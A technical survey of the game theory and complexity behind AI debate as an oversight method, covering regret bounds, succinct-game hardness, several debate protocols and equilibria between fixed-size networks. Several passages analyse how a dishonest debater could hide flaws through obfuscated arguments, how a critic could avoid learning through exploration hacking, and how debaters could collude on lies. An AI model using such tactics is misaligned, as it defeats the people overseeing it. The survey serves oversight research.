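The proof of the swap regret bound has a gap. The algorithm as printed adds strategies only in the first log T rounds, about 20 rounds in a run of a million, which keeps the list short if there is no hidden set. But the proof works only if the list grows whenever it is missing a better strategy. An opponent who changed tactics in round 21 could make an unlisted strategy the best response for the rest of the run. If a hidden set exists, letting the list keep growing would fix this, because it can grow at most r times.

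The bound is useful only for small r. Ignoring constants, reaching an average swap regret of 0.05 takes about 1.8 billion rounds when r is 100. If the hidden set contained every grammatical text of 500 tokens, r would be astronomically large.

The assumption is also better at excluding nonsense than at excluding lies. In the three-by-two debate from the start of the report, a fabricated quote earns 0.9 when the critic attacks logic, while honesty earns 0.6, so no hidden set can include honesty and exclude the fabricated quote. A tempting lie sometimes wins, so it will usually belong to the set too. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be restrictive and suggest letting the good strategies depend on what the opponent does.

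### Is a trained language model an oracle?

The closest thing to an oracle call in practice is a training run. A developer freezes the opponent and trains a debater against it using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. To match the theory, the debater must train against every version of the opponent so far, not just the latest. Each call depends on the previous one's result, so the developer can't run them all at once. If each took an hour, 1.1 million calls would take more than 120 years.

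Reinforcement learning improves a model in small steps and can stop where no small change helps, so it may not return a best response. That makes it weaker than the oracle in Hazan and Koren's lower bound. But it may be stronger in another way, because a well-trained model might answer a weak argument with one far better than it needs to win, which the oracle in the hill game never does.

Some training methods come closer to a smooth oracle. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the model's original behaviour. Suppose the reward for a text is its total payoff against all past opponents, and the penalty is a constant τ times the relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the original. The distribution that maximises this objective gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(total payoff/τ). Hedge would produce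 the same distribution if it started from the original model's probabilities instead of equal weights.

Starting from a good model reduces the number of rounds needed, because the regret bound then contains ln(1/p) instead of ln N, where p is the original model's probability of writing the best argument. If each of that argument's 500 tokens had a probability of about 37%, ln(1/p) would be about 500, and 100,000 rounds would be enough instead of 1.1 million.

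A real training run falls short of this ideal. It learns only from texts that the model writes, and a text with a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰ will never appear by chance. Training can still reach such a text if partial versions of its argument already earn more than the alternatives. But it may never find an argument that works only when complete, or one that the model avoids through exploration hacking. Developers also usually reward average payoffs, not totals, so they would have to shrink the penalty steadily as the record of past debates grew.

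*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) defines an approximate oracle whose answer may fall short of the best by a fixed amount for each unit of weight in the record. A developer could estimate a lower bound on this shortfall by training several debaters from different starting points against the same frozen opponents. If one run wins 62% of its debates and another wins 70%, the first fell short by at least 8 percentage points.

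Block and colleagues also study getting around the lower bound by restricting the opponent. In their prediction problem, an adversary chooses the inputs but can't make any input more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader then achieves low regret with one oracle call per round. But any learner that must commit to a rule before seeing the input needs time of order 1/√σ in the worst case.

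In debate, the inputs would be the critic's statements and the reference distribution would be the original language model. If the critic learned to repeat one argument that had probability e⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the original model, the worst-case time would rise above 10¹⁰⁸. The restriction therefore helps only while the critic still argues much as it did before training.

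## How hard is optimal play when a game is given only by its rules?

Hazan and Koren's lower bound applies to algorithms that can only look up payoffs and ask for best responses. In an oversight game, the judge is often a program whose code the developer can also read. This helps, but optimal play is still hard to find, and in long debates finding it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Measuring difficulty against the rules

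A succinct game is described by a short program or set of rules instead of a full table of payoffs. In the standard version, the program is a circuit that takes the two players' strategies as bit strings and outputs a payoff. Two 500-token statements fit into about 15,600 bits, but the payoff table for a game in which each player makes one such statement has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries. Complexity theorists therefore study how an algorithm's running time grows with the length of the rules.

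Three classes of problems mark the levels of difficulty:

- S₂ᴾ contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast judge can settle by reading two short written arguments, one for each answer, whose writers cannot see each other's text. The writer on the correct side must have an argument that wins against anything the other could write.
- PSPACE, the class in the debate theorem, limits a computer's memory but not its time.
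- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

Each class contains the one before it, and S₂ᴾ contains NP. Only EXP is known to contain problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, though few theorists doubt that the other two do as well.

### The exact value and the approximate value

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor proved in 1995 that computing the exact value of a succinct zero-sum game is EXP-complete. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues give another proof in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*. They represent a computation as a circuit of AND and OR gates, then turn the circuit into a game. One player spreads its probability equally over the wires and marks each wire as true or false. The other player picks a check, such as whether an OR gate marked true has an input marked true, and wins if the check fails. The first player can avoid losing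 on average only if the circuit's output is true. A short program can describe a circuit with exponentially many gates, so the exact value of a succinct game can reveal the result of an exponentially long computation.

This result depends on extreme precision. The first player can mark a false wire as true with a tiny probability, and the error at an OR gate can be as large as the sum of the errors at its two inputs. After 100 layers of OR gates, the first player can pass off a false output as true and lose less than 10⁻³⁰ on average. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) notes that the known EXP-hardness proofs for two-player zero-sum games require an error that is at least doubly exponentially small. Developers don't need to know a debater's chance of winning that precisely.

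Approximating the value is easier. Fortnow and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game's value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is complete for promise-S₂ᴾ, the version of S₂ᴾ in which an algorithm may answer anything when the value falls in the gap between the two cases. The problem is in this class because, as Lipton and Young showed, each player can play nearly optimally by choosing at random from a short list of strategies. Each side can submit such a list as its written argument, and the judge averages the payoffs over all pairs.

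Estimating the value of a game given only by its rules is still hard. Suppose the proposer names values for the variables of a logical formula, and the judge sides with the proposer exactly when those values make the formula true. The value of this game is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not, whatever the critic does. Estimating the value to within a third would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

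Fortnow and colleagues also show that a randomised algorithm can find near-optimal strategies in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. The algorithm runs Hedge without writing down the weights:

1. The weights depend only on the opponent's past moves, so a record of those moves is enough to define the current mixture. The solver makes it possible to draw strategies from that mixture.
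2. The algorithm draws a sample of strategies and asks the solver whether any reply scores above a given level against the sample. Repeating the question at different levels and narrowing down the candidates yields a nearly best reply.
3. After a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies, the algorithm checks whether its strategies are near-optimal. If they are not, it reports failure and can start again.

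The solver thus replaces both the smooth oracle and the exact one from the previous section. Hazan and Koren's bound does not rule this out, because the heights of their hill are secret, whereas the solver can search the rules. If P equalled NP, near-optimal play in these one-shot games would take polynomial time, but computing the exact value would still take exponential time. Using the solver would be hard in practice if the judge were a neural network with billions of weights, because the solver would have to account for all of them.

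Measuring rare failures requires relative rather than absolute precision. If the payoff is the chance that a sabotaged answer gets past the critic, an estimate accurate to within 0.01 can't distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a million. An estimate accurate to within a factor of two could, but it would also show whether the chance is exactly zero, which happens only if a single strategy of the critic catches every possible sabotage. Fortnow and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, this kind of approximation is harder than approximation to within a fixed amount.

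### Checking an equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues' safety case needs evidence that training has reached an approximate equilibrium. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that even checking a proposed equilibrium is hard when the game is succinct. For example, a critic might choose between staying silent, which earns 0, and making a statement, which earns the 0 or 1 that the judge's program outputs. Silence is an equilibrium strategy only if no statement earns 1. One winning statement refutes the equilibrium, but confirming it means ruling out every statement. The problem is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and remains so for approximate equilibria with any tolerance ε below 1. A trained opponent's failure to beat a frozen debater is therefore only weak evidence of an equilibrium.

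Schoenebeck and Vadhan also prove that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player succinct game is at least as hard as S₂ᴾ, even if ε is a constant, and no harder than search problems at the level of Σ₂ᴾ. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, even in zero-sum games.

### Correlated equilibria in games with many players

Some succinct games are easier to solve if the players may coordinate. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing correlated equilibria in many games where a large number of players each have a few strategies. In some of these games, the players form a network and each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours. In others, players choose routes or other resources that become slower as more players use them.

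A correlated equilibrium is a solution of a linear program with one variable for each combination of strategies, which is too many to write down. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm instead works on the dual program, which has few variables but a huge number of constraints. The dual is known in advance to have no solution, but the algorithm runs a standard method for finding one anyway. At each step, the method finds a combination of constraints that its current guess violates. After polynomially many steps, these combinations are enough to prove that no solution exists. A small linear program then turns the proof into a correlated equilibrium that is a mixture of a modest number of distributions in which the players randomise independently.

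The algorithm needs the number of players and the number of strategies per player to be polynomial in the length of the rules, and it needs a fast way to compute a player's average payoff when everyone randomises independently. Debate fails the first condition because each debater can choose among exponentially many texts. In most of the games that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden consider, finding the best correlated equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the complexity of correlated equilibria in games outside this class as a long-standing open problem and reports progress on it.

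Letting the debaters coordinate would not make a zero-sum debate easier to solve. In a correlated equilibrium, neither debater can gain by switching to the strategy that guarantees it the value of the game. Each must therefore already earn that value, so anyone who finds a correlated equilibrium can estimate the value from it. The S₂ᴾ result shows that this estimation is hard.

### Debate as a quantified formula

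In the original debate game, every statement is public. If the judge is a polynomial-time program and the debate has polynomially many statements, deciding who wins under optimal play is PSPACE-complete. A depth-first search can decide it in polynomial space because it examines one transcript at a time and reuses the memory. For ten statements of 500 tokens each, the search would store little more than 5,000 tokens but might have to examine more than 10²³⁴⁹⁴ transcripts.

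The other half of the result is the theorem by Irving and colleagues that optimal debate can settle any question in PSPACE. They prove it by writing the question as a formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate, so that each quantifier becomes a turn in the debate. Take the claim that there is a value of a such that, for every value of b, there is a value of c that makes all three of these statements true:

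- a or c
- b or not c
- not a, or not b, or c

The proposer, who defends the claim, chooses a. The critic then chooses b, the proposer chooses c, and the judge checks the three statements.

| Proposer's a | Critic's b | Proposer's winning c |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | None |

The claim is true, because the proposer can choose a = true and then copy the critic's choice. But a proposer who opens with a = false loses if the critic chooses b = false. Training would then penalise the correct answer because the proposer defended it badly.

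Adding a fourth statement, "not a, or not b", makes the claim false. The critic can now win, but only by copying the proposer's choice of a. If the critic chooses the opposite value, the proposer can satisfy all four statements, and the judge accepts a false claim. The judge's work is trivial in both versions, but the verdict is correct only if the debaters play well.

### The cost of playing optimally

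Irving and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a weak judge can supervise much stronger systems. They conclude that, in theory, only the models' capacity and our ability to train them limit debate. The same theorem shows how hard it is for the models to debate optimally. If a polynomial-time program could play both sides of every debate optimally, we could answer any PSPACE question by letting two copies debate and reading the verdict, so P would equal PSPACE. Accepting slightly weaker play doesn't help, because the value of the formula game is always 0 or 1 and even a rough estimate of it answers the question.

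With three variables, the debaters can check all eight combinations. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the judge reads only 100 choices. No known method solves all such formulas in less than exponential time.

Training can take far longer than a debate, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A network of polynomial size that played perfectly on every question of a given length would be a small circuit for a PSPACE-complete problem, and few complexity theorists believe that such circuits exist. Even where good circuits exist, finding them can still be hard. Fortnow and colleagues consider a game in which one player names a circuit meant to solve satisfiability and the other names a satisfiable formula that the circuit might fail to solve. If small circuits for satisfiability exist, their algorithm finds a short list of circuits, at least three-quarters of which solve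 any given satisfiable formula, but it needs an NP solver to find them.

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how much computation an honest debater may need. The fastest method they cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes of up to n bits, so for 200-bit numbers the debater needs about 10³⁰ steps before it can make its opening statement. If a dishonest debater can do the counting but its critic can't, the liar can put its whole error into one half of the range each time the range is split. A critic who has to guess which half is wrong will guess correctly ten times in a row in only about one debate in a thousand. Researchers have designed other debate protocols in which the honest side needs much less computation.

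### What hidden moves add

When all moves are public, a search can evaluate each position separately. When some moves are hidden, the best reply depends on how likely the opponent is to have made each hidden move, which depends on the rest of the game. Suppose each debater makes one statement. If the critic reads the proposer's statement before replying, deciding who wins is a Σ₂ᴾ problem. If both write at the same time, computing the exact value of the game is EXP-complete. Approximating that value is no harder than Σ₂ᴾ, so hiding a single move makes the problem harder only when we want extreme precision.

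Finding exact solutions to longer games with hidden moves is also EXP-complete, provided the players remember their own moves and what they have seen. These games are at least as hard to solve as the one-shot game, and they can be solved in exponential time using the sequence form.

This may also apply to debates with no hidden moves. Irving and colleagues note that a game with public moves can behave like one with hidden information when a model playing it has limited capacity. For instance, a debater that can't keep track of a long transcript has to act as if it had not seen parts of it.

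### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

These theorems imply that no fast program plays every debate well, but they allow for one that plays well in every debate people would actually hold. Go programs reach superhuman strength without playing perfectly, and people rarely ask questions that resemble quantified formulas with 100 variables. The theorems don't establish how often hard cases arise, so they cannot show that debate will fail on typical questions.

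However, a game of Go between two strong programs mainly shows which of them played better. It gives weaker evidence about whether the opening position was a win for one side, which is the kind of fact a developer wants from a debate. Developers also want debate mainly for hard questions, which people can't answer or check by themselves. The debaters choose which points to argue about, so a dishonest debater could steer towards a point that its opponent can't work out. This makes hard cases more common than if questions arose at random.

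How much this matters depends on the guarantee required. Buhl and colleagues' safety case allows a small fraction of mistakes, so it could still hold despite hard questions if they were rare and errors on them did little harm.

AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, suggests weakening the guarantee for debate. Current theorems don't cover questions that have no perfect answer, for which "the debate could output anything". AISI would like debate to return at least the model's honest best guess. Under one tentative definition, a model is honest if no small circuit can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. If a small circuit could tell them apart, the model could probably have done so too.

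## Does a cheap honest strategy make honesty easy to learn?

Training can only teach debaters to win honestly if they have enough computing power to run an honest winning strategy. The theorem that debate can settle any PSPACE question assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not guarantee a strategy that real debaters can run. Three later protocols do, each for a narrower set of questions. Training still has to find the strategy, and whether it does depends on what the protocol rewards and how well the debaters know the judge.

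### Arguments that are cheap to make and costly to refute

A liar can win a debate without more computing power than its critic. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and asks whether the result, x, is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test which shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The proposer says that x is prime anyway. If x were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so the proposer splits that range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but to find out which, it would have to factorise x, and nobody knows how to do that quickly on an ordinary computer. When the critic picks an interval, the proposer splits it into ten again. A critic who guesses each time reaches the factor in about one debate in 10³⁰⁰.

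In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can locate it. Making such an argument takes almost no work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that these arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, and they suspect that training would lead debaters towards them in some settings.

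*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, considers a countermeasure in which the critic multiplies two primes it chooses and gives the product to a fresh copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate. If the copy also claims that no interval contains a factor, the critic can refute it by producing one. This works only if the critic can make problems with known answers that look just like the real ones, which it can't do for some problems. For example, a proof-of-work puzzle asks for an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into a value of a required form, and making such a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. The copy could also answer that it doesn't know.

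### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the proposer write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and asks a person at most one question about it. If the argument has T steps, each debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant.

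An honest debater wins this game even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. To find any false step, the critic only has to go through the steps and predict what a person would say about each.

People don't always agree, so in a second version the proposer states the probability that a person would accept each step, and the critic can dispute it. The number of human judgments still doesn't grow with T, provided that small errors in the probabilities change the final result by at most K times the size of the error, for some constant K. With K = 1, however, the protocol as printed calls for about 20 million judgments to settle one disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

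The main limitation is the length of the argument. A model may have learned a shortcut from its entire training data, and a justification that people could check might be almost as long as the data. If the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and a person needs 1,000 smaller steps to check each one, the full argument has a million steps. Expanding only the step that the critic disputes would cut this to 2,000, but the critic would have to choose that step without seeing the others expanded, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

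### Estimating instead of refuting

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, the prover breaks its answer into q sub-claims and the estimator assigns a probability to each, so a critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover picks one sub-claim, says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks that sub-claim down in turn. If the prover named the right direction, it earns the difference between the old estimate and the new one that follows from the next round. If it named the wrong direction, it loses that difference. After the last round, a person's verdict replaces the new estimate.

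In the example of the primes, the estimator knows that one of the ten claims is false. If it can't tell the intervals apart, it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks an interval and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can gain from a hidden flaw only if it can find the flaw.

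Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. Their construction starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. Whenever a test based on the prover's strategy can distinguish the estimates from the true answers, the construction adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. It must stop after a limited number of adjustments, so the final estimator needs only a bounded factor more computation than the prover. That factor contains 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims; for ten, this term is about a billion. Nobody could carry out the construction in practice, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists but gives developers no way to build one.

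An honest prover also has to find a stable way of breaking down its answer. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from defining stability with conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each sub-claim.

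The guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the prover, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses a best response. In every such equilibrium, even an approximate one, the prover answers at least 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, but the conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, five levels of sub-claims and ε = 0.01, an honest prover can count on an average payoff of only 1/4,096. The estimator must be precise enough to detect a payoff this small, which by the paper's formula multiplies its computation by about 170 billion. The theorem also requires that the prover be able to answer every sub-claim correctly on all but about one question in 410,000.

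### Checking evidence at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of questions with a much simpler critic. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are sound and support it. The proposer lists 66 supporting papers. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so at least 17 entries on the list are wrong. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random, without knowing which papers are flawed, has a chance of at least 17/66 (slightly more than 1/4) of finding a wrong entry.

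If the proposer lists only 50 papers, a single wrong entry can overturn the majority, and a random pick finds it one time in 50. Fractional block sensitivity is the inverse of this chance, so it is about 4 for the first list and 50 for this one. It is written ρ because it turns out to measure the same thing as stability.

For other kinds of argument, the critic finds ρ with a linear program. The program gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17. The critic then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, reversing the proposer's wrong answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 and the critic picks one of them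 with probability at least 1/ρ.

The rules set a limit on ρ, and a proposer whose argument exceeds it loses at once. With a limit of 4, a true claim that 65 of the 99 papers support would lose, because its ρ is 65/16, so the proposer needs at least 66 papers. Arguments in which every step has to hold do worst, since their ρ equals the number of steps. The limit lets the critic reject the ten-interval argument about x without factorising anything, but it also rules out most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical sub-claims and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

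The sub-claim that the critic picks becomes the next claim to break down, and a person checks the last one. After d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever the proposer does. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs give a 99% chance of catching a false answer. If each claim has q sub-claims, the full tree has qᵈ entries at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion for q = 99 and five levels.

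No protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Li and colleagues prove that a checker who is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9ρᵈ verdicts, or about 920 in the example. Their result assumes that every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. The proof finds a set of bottom-level verdicts whose reversal would change the conclusion, chosen so that a checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about any verdict in the set. A checker who asks too few questions therefore usually sees the same verdicts whether the conclusion is true or false. The bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only one question, because it counts the critic's own predictions of what people would say and the critic has gone through the whole argument.

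| Protocol | What the proposer must supply | What the critic must do | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient | The full argument in steps people can check | Find a false step | The honest side wins against any opponent |
| Prover-estimator | A stable breakdown and correct answers to its sub-claims | Give estimates that this particular prover can't fault | If the prover commits first, it is right on most questions |
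| Fractional block sensitivity | A breakdown with ρ below the limit and correct answers to its sub-claims | Calculate the weights and sample | An honest proposer always wins, and a false answer loses at least one run in ρᵈ |

### What a winning strategy saves

In the three-by-two debate, honesty is the proposer's best response only while the critic keeps its attacks balanced, so training has to get both debaters right at the same time. In doubly-efficient debate and in Li and colleagues' protocol, a proposer who knows the answer and has a suitable argument for it wins whatever the critic does. Honesty is then a best response to every critic, including one that is cycling or badly trained, so we can tell what the proposer should do without computing an equilibrium.

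Honesty gets a higher reward than lying only if the critic catches some lies, since honest and lying proposers both always win against a useless critic. Li and colleagues' protocol helps here because, for a rule as simple as a majority vote, the critic's part is a short calculation that developers could program instead of training a model to do it. Only the proposer would then be learning, against an opponent that never changes.

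Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. For the critic this is only approximately true. If a proposer always hid its false claim in the same place, a critic who went straight there would catch it every time, while a critic who samples might need a thousand runs. After enough runs, though, sampling catches almost every lie, so no other strategy can do much better.

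Prover-estimator debate has no strategy of this kind for the estimator. If training gave the prover a way to factorise x, the prover would know which of the ten 90% estimates was too high and could earn 0.9 by pointing to the flaw in its own argument. The theorem allows the estimator to query the prover's strategy, so the estimator could recover by using the prover's new skill, but it would first have to learn to do so. Each later change in the prover could leave the estimator out of date again, so training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium would mean at least partly retraining the estimator after every significant change.

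This is a reason to expect dominant strategies to be easier to learn. Li and colleagues state that training for them is "much more stable and tractable" in practice, but they neither report nor cite an experiment that shows this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training language models with prover-estimator debate as an open question. One could test whether dominant strategies are easier to learn by training the same model under both protocols on questions with known answers, then comparing how often it ends up honest and how much that varies between training runs.

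Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, the incentive to be honest can be weak. In the example with five levels, a proposer that hides its lies well might lose only one run in 1,024. Training would reward it for lying in the other 1,023, so a single run for each question would rarely reveal that honesty does better.

### Learning what the judge accepts

All three protocols assume that honest debaters can predict human verdicts. The doubly-efficient protocol, for instance, relies on what models learn about human judgment before and during debate training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn the judge's rule. They point out that a winning strategy can exist even if the debaters can't find it. In their model, the debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be using. In each round they receive a question,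 the proposer answers it, both sides argue, and the debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer.

A small example shows how learning can stall. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round, and the proposer has two arguments. One makes the judge return the correct answer whatever the critic replies. With the other, the judge sides with whatever the critic says. The proposer doesn't know which is which, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only when it loses.

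If the critic always lets the proposer's answer stand, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. It then wins every round and never corrects itself. If the critic always contradicts the proposer, the proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average before it finds the right answer and the conclusive argument.

The two critics have the same worst-case losses, because any critic can face a proposer it never beats. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose measuring a critic by its regret, which leaves out the rounds it could not have won. The number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. A critic rewarded for each win during training would probably try contradicting the proposer sooner or later, so the example is most worrying when combined with exploration hacking, where the critic might avoid trying it.

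Lechner and colleagues also argue that cooperating debaters can learn in some cases where opposed debaters can't. In their example, the judge always answers one special question correctly, whatever the debaters say. Every other question has a known answer but its own winning argument, which the proposer has to guess. In the worst case the proposer loses half of its debates on those questions, so a standard that considers only the worst case gives it no reason to do better on the special question. It may keep guessing on the special question forever, and if that question comes up every round, half of its answers are wrong. Cooperating debaters would learn the answer from the first verdict.

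The proof does not show that opposed debaters must fail. A proposer who repeats the last verdict on the special question makes at most one mistake. The problem is the worst-case standard, under which this proposer does no better than one who keeps guessing.

Cooperation would also be hard to train. The correct answers never appear in the protocol, so developers can't reward the debaters for making few mistakes. They would have to reward both debaters based on the verdicts, and Irving and colleagues warned that debaters who share a reward could collude on lies.

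Wrong verdicts do more damage in this model than in ordinary learning. Let d now stand for the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee, without randomising, when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues construct a case with one repeated question and 4d possible arguments. Exactly one argument makes the judge say yes if the answer is yes, and none does if the answer is no. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 2d rounds to try them all. If they alternate between yes and no in the meantime, they make d mistakes.

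Now suppose the judge wrongly says no the first k times that the decisive argument comes up. The debaters have to try each argument more than k times before they can rule it out, and over 4kd rounds they make at least kd − 1/4 mistakes on average, whatever method they use. With d = 10, at most 2.5% of the verdicts are wrong, but the debaters answer about a quarter of the questions wrongly. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. This is a harsh case because the judge's errors fall on the rounds that would have taught the debaters something. Lechner and colleagues also prove that cooperating debaters who randomise can always keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd.

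Li and colleagues' protocol is vulnerable to wrong verdicts for a different reason, which is that it treats a single loss as proof of a lie. In the five-level example, catching a false answer with 99% certainty takes about 4,700 runs. If the person who checks the final sub-claim is wrong 1% of the time, an honest proposer should expect to lose about 47 of those runs. The judge could compare loss rates instead, but a careful liar might lose only about 0.1 percentage points more often than an honest proposer. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of runs per question, even if the judge's error rate were known exactly.

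## Does an equilibrium exist when the players are neural networks of fixed size?

Nash's theorem assumes that players can mix their strategies in any proportions. A neural network with a fixed number of weights can produce only some of those mixtures, so a game between two networks may have no equilibrium for training to reach. Letting each player choose at random among many networks restores an equilibrium. But developers usually train a single pair, and gradient methods search only for points where neither network can do better by making a small change.

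### How existence can fail

Suppose that in matching pennies, where the first player wants the two choices to match, each player can choose heads only with probability 0.2 or 0.8. If both use the same probability, the first player wins 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they use different ones, it wins 32% of the time. One player can therefore always gain 36 percentage points by switching, so no pair of probabilities is close to an equilibrium. If the players can use every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the game again has its usual equilibrium, in which both use 0.5.

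The assumption that fails is convexity. A set of strategies is convex if it contains every average of its members, so the set {0.2, 0.8} is not convex because it leaves out 0.5. Brouwer's theorem, on which Nash's proof relies, needs a convex set. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, point out that networks can also violate this assumption, because there may be no third network of the same size whose behaviour is the average of two others. Treating the weights as the strategies closes the gaps, but then the payoff is no longer a simple function of the strategy, and the theorems that guarantee an equilibrium don't apply.

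In the three-by-two debate, restricting only the critic removes the honest equilibrium. Suppose the critic must attack quotes either 20% or 80% of the time. The proposer gets 0.6 by being honest in both cases, but it can get 0.76 by fabricating a quote when the rate is 20%, or by including a logical error when the rate is 80%. The proposer therefore always gains by lying, and the critic then gains by switching to the other rate.

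If the proposer had to commit to a strategy before the critic chose, it would still be honest, because only honesty guarantees it a payoff of 0.6. This is one advantage of the Stackelberg equilibrium used in prover-estimator debate, and such an equilibrium can exist when a Nash equilibrium doesn't. Training the proposer against the critic's current strategy doesn't give it this reason to be honest.

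### Choosing among networks at random

In 1952, Irving Glicksberg proved that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's set of strategies is closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. The sets don't have to be convex. Network weights kept within fixed limits meet the first condition, and the payoffs of most networks meet the second. On a real computer, weights have limited precision, so there are finitely many networks and Nash's theorem already guarantees a mixed equilibrium.

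Here a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete sets of weights. A developer could deploy it like a set of network versions saved during training, drawing one at random for each debate. A critic that chose between its 20% and 80% settings with equal probability would attack quotes half the time on average, and honesty would again be the proposer's best response.

Any guarantee would then apply to the collection of networks as a whole. If one proposer in a hundred always lied, the collection could still be very close to equilibrium. A developer who drew a single network and used it everywhere would have a 1% chance of deploying one that always lies, and tests on a few of the others would not reveal the problem.

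In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) estimate how many networks such a collection needs. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. For networks with p parameters each, Arora and colleagues prove that if a generator can produce any single image, then about p·ln(p/ε)/ε² generators, chosen with equal probability, form an ε-equilibrium with a discriminator that always guesses. The proof samples networks from an ideal mixture, much as Lipton and Young sampled strategies. Discriminators with nearly equal weights behave almost alike, so only finitely many differ meaningfully, and the logarithm of their number is roughly p·ln(p/ε).

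If constants are ignored, networks with a million parameters would need about 7 billion generators at ε = 0.05. Arora and colleagues also combine the generators into one network, which runs them all on the same input and uses a selector to silence all but one. This network has a single set of weights, but its size grows with the square of p.

The experiments used at most five generators and five discriminators, and training also set the probability of using each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using five pairs raised the Inception Score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single pair with about five times as many parameters scored 7.34. These scores measure image quality, so they are not direct evidence of how close the networks were to equilibrium.

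The equilibrium also guarantees less than it seems to. A discriminator with p parameters can't distinguish the real distribution from a generator that only reproduces a list of roughly p/ε² samples. Similarly, a small critic may find no errors in a proposer's answers because it is too small to detect them.

### Networks that chase each other

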